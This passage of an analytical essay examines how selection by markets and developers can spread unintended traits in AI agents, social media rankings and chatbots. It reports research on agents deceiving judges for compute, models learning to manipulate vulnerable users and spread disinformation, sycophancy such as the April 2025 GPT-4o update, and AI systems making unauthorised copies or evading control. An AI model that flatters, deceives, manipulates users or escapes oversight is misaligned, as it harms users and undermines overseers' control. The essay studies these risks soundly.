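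Settling the question requires an intervention, like repainting a ball in Sober's toy. A developer could train some of the flattery out of version D, leave its accuracy and speed unchanged, and see whether people still prefer it. An ordinary A/B test between A and D could show that users return more often to D, but not which of the several differences between the versions is responsible.

The simplified equation works for released weights, which many machines can run unchanged, but not for fine-tuned descendants. If developers trained each of the four copies to flatter by one point less than its original, mean flattery would end at 2.25, lower than it began, even though flattering versions had left more copies. A company can therefore select for a trait and train against it at the same time. Conversely, the trends on Hugging Face could come entirely from the transmission term.

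Harris uses this kind of mathematics to model AI systems that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each line receives. Under the model's assumptions, if deceiving the human judges gets a system more computing power than its real ability would, selection favours both deception and ability. Harris suggests that allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks, instead of by human judgement, may help.

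### Selection in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found that a well-defined criterion can still produce a bad result. Each run of their experiment had 20 AI agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

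In the two market conditions, agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a new agent. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had information about how payment worked. The agents received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't have planned a strategy.

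The researchers ran each of three conditions ten times:

- Accuracy condition: each wrong answer cost 500 units, and the length of an answer made no difference. An agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even.
- Token condition: each token of output, meaning a word or piece of a word, cost one unit, and mistakes cost nothing. An agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer.
- Neutral condition: there were no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with agents that had rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts.

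| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The agents' later prompts differed by condition. In the accuracy condition they contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while in the token condition they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". By the end of eight of the ten token runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral runs.

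The neutral condition matters because rewriting might change prompts in a consistent direction even without selection. Accuracy there rose by 29 percentage points. This rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that the model tends to make prompts more elaborate. The final gap between 94% in the accuracy condition and 67% in the neutral condition is therefore a fairer measure of selection's effect than the accuracy condition's whole rise from 37%. Rewriting alone could have produced the longer answers in the accuracy condition, since they were not significantly longer than the neutral ones. The fall to 10% in the token condition is clearer evidence of selection because accuracy rose in the neutral condition.

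The researchers set the payment rules, so they know what was selected for, which the figures for the four chatbots could not show. In the token condition, a wrong answer had no effect on an agent's balance. The instruction to stay silent spread because it saved tokens, so saving tokens was its selected function, and inaccuracy was a correlated trait. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model, which gets more sums right when it writes out the steps, and not from the market.

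The original prompt describes an assistant for "an arithmetic-answering service", so an agent that gets nine sums in ten wrong is plainly defective by that standard. It is doing fairly well, though, if judged by what kept its prompt in the population. In the last round, the average agent used 160 tokens per answer and still lost 60 units.

The experiment shows that selection can ruin a useful trait without anyone in the market wanting or noticing it, but it is deliberately artificial. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings after a pilot. They chose accuracy and token use because they already knew the two were linked. The agents didn't trade or communicate, and no condition charged for both mistakes and tokens. Real buyers would soon check a few arithmetic answers. The researchers expect more trouble where buyers can't or don't check the work,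 which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated users copying one another's AI settings. Each of 512 simulated users chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. The models played games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player can gain more by taking advantage of the others. Users could see how much others earned, but not their strategies, and tended to copy the settings of those who earned more. In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish settings, depending on the game, and the groups did badly. Cooperation survived better in groups of four.

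These simulated users select a setting only for its earnings, and they adopt the strategy that produces those earnings without seeing it. Real customers may also be loyal to a brand or reluctant to switch, so Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of possible risks, not a forecast.

### Breeding and going feral

Some researchers expect selection to make AI systems dangerous. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, and that competition between companies and countries will favour deceptive and power-seeking systems. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They worry about both, but especially about a shift from breeder to ecosystem scenarios.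 Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao also warn of uncontrolled AI evolution, though in the title of their 2026 paper they deny that selfishness is what makes it dangerous.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and these dogs meet the conditions as fully as wolves do. A population is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich think AI systems still qualify because people decide which versions to launch, change or abandon. Domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, however, since people also breed fighting dogs and could select AI weapons for deadliness. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry adds that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

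Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but worry that it could let selection continue outside human control. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems reproducing and competing without supervision would be a grave danger, so the two sides mostly disagree about how near that is.

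A trait can have a selected function in either scenario. Boudry and Friederich say that describing a cocker spaniel's genes as manipulating breeders by making the dog irresistibly cute adds nothing, because human tastes already explain the floppy ears. They are right, but the ears, like a Basset hound's, can still have the function of making the dog look cute. Similarly, flattery could spread because users like it, without any scheming by the model and while developers fully control which versions they release.

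Boudry and Friederich's case for domestication is strongest for traits that people recognise and dislike. They expect developers to weed out models that show signs of selfishness or deceit, but developers may not weed out a trait that pleases customers or escapes notice. They acknowledge that market competition can produce results that no firm intended, and that a product may beat its rivals simply by manipulating customers. Their argument therefore counts against the claim that competition will make AI systems seek power by default, but not against the claim that competition could give some traits unintended functions.

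Punishing bad behaviour doesn't necessarily stop it. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can favour AI systems that help people if people are good at identifying the helpful ones and restore those first after a failure. But when people can't identify them reliably, harsh penalties can give a system more to gain from appearing compliant or evading control than from complying. As in the token market, such behaviour can spread even if the systems intend nothing.

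## Engagement in recommender systems

The token market was a simulation, but social media companies have spent years choosing between versions of real recommender systems by measuring how users react. Outside researchers have audited and altered some of these systems, and leaked documents show what staff at one company knew about its own.

### How a feed ranks posts by engagement

A recommender that ranks posts by engagement works roughly like this:

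1. It gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, and often from other accounts too.
2. For each post, a predictive model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as liking it or replying to it.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It shows the posts with the highest totals first.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023. One was lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. If a system predicted only likes and replies, a post's score would be:

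score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply)

Here P is the probability of each action and w is its weight. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 30, and the system has two posts to rank for one user:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of a new garden | 20% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| A stranger's insult to one party's voters | 5% | 4% | 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.25 |

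The insulting post ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the garden post. If a reply had a weight of 5, the two posts would tie, and with any lower weight the garden post would rank first. The formula has no term for anger, so a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one.

The company can then run an A/B test in which some users get a reply weight of 30 and others get 3. If the first group comments more and returns more often, the company can keep the weight of 30 without anyone looking at which posts moved up.

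People seem to reply to posts they object to. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied X (formerly Twitter) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), 715 users completed a survey about 19 values, such as humility and hedonism, and X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers explain in Fast Company Middle East that users like posts far more often than they reply, but their replies often go to posts that clash with their values, and X weights replies much more heavily than likes.

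### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a major change to News Feed, the stream of posts that users see first. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, said the aim was more connection with people and less "consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg cited research finding that passively watching was worse for well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

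Internal documents reveal another motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from memos and training videos that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) adds that the company quickly drew up its plan in December 2017, after seeing the decline.

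The company measured success in points: one for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. Emoji reactions, including the angry face, had counted five times as much as a like since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Reactions earned extra points because they were supposed to show that a post had made a greater emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021), and an angry face can show this as well as a heart can.

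The change succeeded by the company's own measures. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many of the users Facebook's data scientists surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse.

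Facebook researchers came to think that the weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In an internal report of April 2019, two researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had caused the share of its posts that were negative to rise from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works".

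This is weak evidence about how much the change affected politics. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic, so it had reason to complain, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. A research firm found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but those months followed clashes over Catalan independence. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. The documents are much better evidence of what staff believed and how managers responded.

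One part of the formula raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. She wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was the measure that the points added up to. In 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content.

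### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's feed from outside the company. In February 2023, they had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from. Without this comparison, an angry feed might reflect only whom people had chosen to follow.

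The results below are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much answers varied across the chronological tweets. A positive number means a higher value for the engagement ranking.

| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Author expresses hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
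| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users therefore slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, but liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in date order. Twitter's own randomised tests had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when participants specified the values they wanted to see, the resulting order of tweets was also uncorrelated with the engagement order.

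Readers reported slightly more happiness with the engagement ranking, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had predicted more happiness and less anger, because companies test whether users return and pleasant feelings should bring people back, but such tests evidently don't guarantee a pleasant feed.

Asking people what they want isn't a complete remedy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Re-ranking so few tweets can't show what a platform could do with millions. The audit also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally.

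### Field experiments with and without effects

Newer experiments changed what people saw for weeks or months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 4,965 American users spent about seven weeks in 2023 on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch measurably changed users' party identification or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other).

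The asymmetry may help explain why earlier experiments that replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one found no effect on political attitudes. On X, people who tried the algorithm began following conservative activists, and users tended to keep following the same accounts after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed can therefore include posts from accounts that users found through the algorithm.

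The X experiment can't show that engagement ranking by itself favours conservatives. The algorithm promoted posts with far more likes and comments, but Gauthier and colleagues note that effects may also depend on the owner's preferences. An experiment on the smaller network Bluesky avoids this problem because the researchers wrote the ranking rules themselves. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, they assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three feeds for two months around the 2024 election. The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content, so engagement ranking can evidently promote outrage even if no owner wants it to. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that this feed also made people perceive more political polarisation. A feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users showed less contentious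 content, and Northwestern University (2026) says it did so without spoiling people's experience.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) reports a larger test, in which a browser extension gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either the usual feed ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months. One alternative ranked posts that showed compassion or reasoning higher and insults and outrage lower, and another added reliable news. Across the five alternatives, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

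The small effect on polarisation resembles one from a shorter experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which moved hostile political posts up or down on X and found a difference of about two points. But null results about attitudes don't settle why a company keeps a ranking system. A company could keep one because of the angry posts it promotes, even if those posts changed nobody's mind. Stray and colleagues' results on time spent are more useful for that question. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

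### Whether divisive content is selected for

When companies select for engagement, an individual post's divisiveness is probably part of why it gets selected. In Sober's toy, green balls fall through the holes only because they are also small, so repainting one wouldn't change whether it falls. Making a post less hostile, however, may well reduce its replies. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment in which toxic content caused more engagement. If hostility brings replies and replies raise a post's score, hostility helps get the post shown, roughly as sharpness helps a knife sell.

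A false story may spread because it is shocking, and an equally shocking true story might spread just as far. In that case, falsehood would only be correlated with the trait that makes posts do well, even though the ranking spreads many false stories.

It is harder to establish whether a company kept a whole ranking system *because* it promotes divisive posts. On Facebook, the changes by Stray and colleagues reduced active time, as expected if divisive posts had been holding people's attention. On X, four of the five alternatives appeared to increase it. X's usual ranking may still have done better than the versions the company tested against it, because selection can only favour the best version available. But its divisiveness doesn't seem to have been necessary for keeping people there, so it may be a correlated trait of that system. Neither result is decisive, because the alternatives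 changed much more than hostility, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and time spent is only one of the measures a company might use to choose a ranking.

### Models, weights, posts and habits

Selection happens at several places in this process, and the predictive model is the least likely to have acquired the function of making people angry. Training improves its predictions, so the function of any part that detects insults would be to predict replies. The model would predict replies just as well if the company gave them a negative weight and used the predictions to hide insults.

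The weights are more clearly connected to what the company wants. Engineers try different sets of weights, keep one, and build the next version from it. Facebook kept heavy weights on comments and reshares after they passed tests that measured interactions and daily use, so raising those numbers is a selected function of the weights.

Posts mostly don't form lineages. Ranking a post highly gives it more viewers but no descendants unless people reshare it or imitate it. A creator's habit of writing a certain kind of post does last. The Polish party's negativity and the Spanish parties' attacks fit this description well, because by their own account the parties kept doing what got engagement. But they knowingly used the attacks to get engagement, so the attacks' intended and selected functions were the same, even though the parties regretted them.

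Ordinary users may pick up such habits with less awareness. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies with 7,295 participants in a simulated social network. Engagement ranking filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured people's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, which affected their intentions to post more of them. A habit could plausibly spread this way without anyone planning it, although the studies measured intentions rather than years of actual posting.

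### Whether engagement was the aim all along

A sceptic can reply that the ranking raised engagement because Facebook wanted it to, so its selected function was an intended one. The company sells its users' attention to advertisers, its staff worried about falling engagement, and its chief executive would not accept a fix that materially reduced interactions.

A 2026 verdict gives the sceptic some support. A Los Angeles jury found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury concluded Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a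 judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a few days later.

European regulators have raised similar complaints under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026. The Commission thought TikTok's endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "entirely meritless". In July the Commission reached preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services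 Act* (MediaPost, 2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. These findings are weaker evidence of intention than the verdict, because they are provisional and because the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, describes the law as making platforms responsible for their effects on users, which may or may not be intended.

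The sceptic is right about engagement. But Facebook also announced an aim of improving well-being, and that was the change's intended function on theories that count only purposes a designer has communicated. Users told the company that their feeds had got worse, but it kept the new ranking after tests showed gains in comments and daily use. Even if Zuckerberg sincerely wanted to improve well-being, the company doesn't appear to have kept the ranking for that reason.

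A company can also want engagement without wanting anger. Stepanov's memo suggests that Zuckerberg might have accepted her fix if it had not reduced interactions, so he seems to have tolerated the divisive content rather than aimed at it. Gizmodo's index of the leaked documents includes a launch that used predicted anger to reduce the influence of angry reactions on ranking, which a company that wanted anger would probably not have built. By 2019 Facebook's staff could foresee the effect, but people can foresee an effect without intending it, as they do with a fan's hum.

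If the ranking got its comments through people's anger, the comparison with a fan's hum fails, because the hum doesn't help the fan cool. The boost for long chains of reshares would then have stayed in the formula partly because it promoted divisive posts, an effect its managers knew about but didn't want. Promoting divisive posts would be a selected function that they had not intended. The documents show that managers kept the boost to protect interactions, but not how many of those interactions came from angry people.

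## Agreeableness and engagement-seeking in chatbots

Chatbot companies, like social media companies, choose between versions of their products partly by how users react. Users may react well to flattery even if nobody meant the chatbot to flatter them. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces a chatbot's flattery to its training data, design and training objectives, whereas a person who flatters the boss usually hopes to gain by it.

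Many studies show that chatbots agree with people too readily, and several show that people like this. Neither finding explains why a company keeps an agreeable model, because that model might also be the company's best at mathematics. An explanation requires evidence that the company released or kept a version because of how its agreeableness affected users.

### Agreement in ratings

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined pairs of replies that people had compared to help developers fine-tune models. Whether a reply matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a persuasive reply that endorsed a user's mistake to one that corrected it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites the study's finding that models changed their answers when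 users disagreed with them. Fine-tuning on such comparisons would tend to make models agree with users more, but the models in the 2023 study are long out of date.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 newer models on personal advice. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Because the readers' verdict never varied, a model that judged quarrels poorly but didn't favor the user would also have sided with the writer well above 0% of the time. In another test, users described harmful or irresponsible things they had done, such as deceiving someone. When the models took a clear position, they approved of the behavior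 47% of the time.

The researchers also ran two experiments to find out whether people like such approval. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. They instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. People rated the approving version's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. The other experiment, in which 804 people read replies to imaginary conflicts, had similar results.

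People also described the approving version as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. Someone asked to rate quality can therefore reward agreement without noticing. Participants said they would return, but nobody checked whether they did.

Users may find some kinds of agreement almost impossible to detect. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with an AI model supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. A person who guesses "increases by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both rules, but can reject the guess after seeing 2-8-14. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the examples without special instructions, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. People who talked to the uninstructed model still became more confident in their guesses.

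This result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it appears. When the researchers told the model to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, so the added flattery did not make people less likely to find it. The model may choose unhelpful examples because it runs the game badly, not because it tends to please people.

### Training on approval

To test what happens when training rewards approval, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models in 2024 on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

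Batu El and James Zou (2025) tuned models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the social media test, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. In the sales test, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. The models behaved this way even when the researchers instructed them to stay truthful.

In both studies, the researchers chose the reward, so they knew that training favoured approval. As in the simulated arithmetic market, the bad behaviour could spread without anyone wanting it. Disinformation may have won the approval of El and Zou's audiences, or it may just have appeared in more vivid posts. The audiences were also language models, which may be swayed by different things than people are. These studies show that training on approval can produce harmful traits, but they don't show that any company's product got its traits this way.

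### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best evidence about a real product comes from OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which made the model flattering. OpenAI trained it on several reward signals, which covered whether replies were correct, helpful and safe, followed the company's guidelines, and were liked by users. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together the changes, including a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days before this account, gives the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

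*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how the company chose this version. Engineers made many candidates, picked the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these with some users. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

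The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH "felt off". It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back a version with good scores. It relied on the A/B tests and released HH.

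Accounts differ over how much the company knew. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, some staff recognised the problem before the release, though that would not mean the company wanted a sycophantic model.

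OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained, and one got it to say that a café selling soggy cereal "has potential" as a business. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to curb the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

HH's win in the A/B tests is the closest thing to direct evidence that a company released a chatbot because of how its flattery affected users. The tests couldn't isolate the effect of flattery because they compared whole versions, and the update also changed memory and included fresher data. But flattery probably helped HH win, since OpenAI's staff later concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. HH was the default for only a few days, so the case is much better evidence of why a company releases a version than of why it keeps one.

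GG, the version that OpenAI restored, dated from late March. OpenAI described its behaviour as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GG's flattery therefore seems to have survived as a correlated trait, whereas OpenAI had released the version that GG replaced, only days earlier, probably in part because people liked its flattery.

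After the withdrawal, the company promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. These changes alter the criteria for selecting versions, so a flattering version could now win an A/B test and still not be released.

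### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that users mourned models that had served them as therapists, friends and romantic partners. OpenAI had given them no time to prepare, as the older models disappeared from a person's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived (Willison, 2025).

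Altman soon announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August every paying user could choose it again. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman's admission that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

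A company had thus brought back a model because customers missed it, which surveys of companionship could not establish. It is less clear which of GPT-4o's qualities they missed. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, so these customers might have been content with a model that was equally warm but more willing to disagree.

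OpenAI later offered warmth in other models. By late 2025 customers could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026. If it did so to recover what people had liked in GPT-4o, then part of GPT-4o's manner outlasted that model.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts on 13 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company's reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day. Business and education customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). The 0.1% figure probably understates the model's appeal, since only paying customers could select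 it. Still, retiring the model over low usage fits Altman's promise in August. Usage helped decide both whether GPT-4o came back and how long it stayed, and a small, devoted following was not enough to keep it.

### Evidence against growing demand for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no sign that recent models are becoming steadily more sycophantic, or that users want them to. One might expect such a trend if companies were competing to please people.

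In March 2026, the researchers recruited 1,510 people in the United States. Each person faced 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how to invest some money, and first said which way they were leaning. For some of the decisions, they then talked for a few minutes to a chatbot built on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The researchers designed an ordinary version to resemble products like ChatGPT and instructed a more sycophantic version to help people feel confident in their initial leaning. In the ordinary version, 62% of the points the chatbot raised supported that leaning, compared with 77% in the more sycophantic one.

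People found the more sycophantic version slightly worse:

| Measure | Average across both versions | Effect of extra sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 3.52 | −0.07 |
| Enjoyment, out of 5 | 3.51 | −0.03 |
| Share wanting the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 percentage points |

The question about wanting the same chatbot again is the most relevant, because the answer could determine which chatbot a participant got next. The difference is small and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but if extra flattery reliably brought users back, the difference should have been in the other direction. People also chose GPT-5.2 more often than GPT-4o, by about 5 percentage points, without knowing which one they had used. The protesters of August 2025 may therefore have been unusual, or a few minutes' discussion of investments may not bring out what they valued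 in GPT-4o.

Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models behind leading chatbots in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model raised more points for the user's inclination than against it, so some sycophancy appears to be normal. But about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary version in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the exaggerated one. The earliest few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024 the level has changed by −0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

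The advice also did less harm than most researchers expected. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people who leaned in opposite directions further apart. The ordinary version brought their decisions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect either way. Regular users of AI seemed to benefit most, perhaps because they had learned to discount a chatbot's encouragement.

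The comparison of models covers only each model's first reply to a question about a decision. A model that gives a restrained answer about savings might still praise a poem excessively. A trend across 102 models could also miss a version like HH, which was released and withdrawn within a week.

### How both sets of results could be true

The experiments compared different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether people want sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, while the alternative condemned those actions. A preference for the approving version may therefore be mostly a dislike of condemnation. Conlon and Schwardmann started from roughly the commercial level of sycophancy and increased it.

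In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, without telling them which was which. The neutral version presented several points of view without taking the user's side. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

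| Experiment | More agreeable version | Alternative | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | About as approving as commercial models | Condemned the user's actions | The agreeable version |
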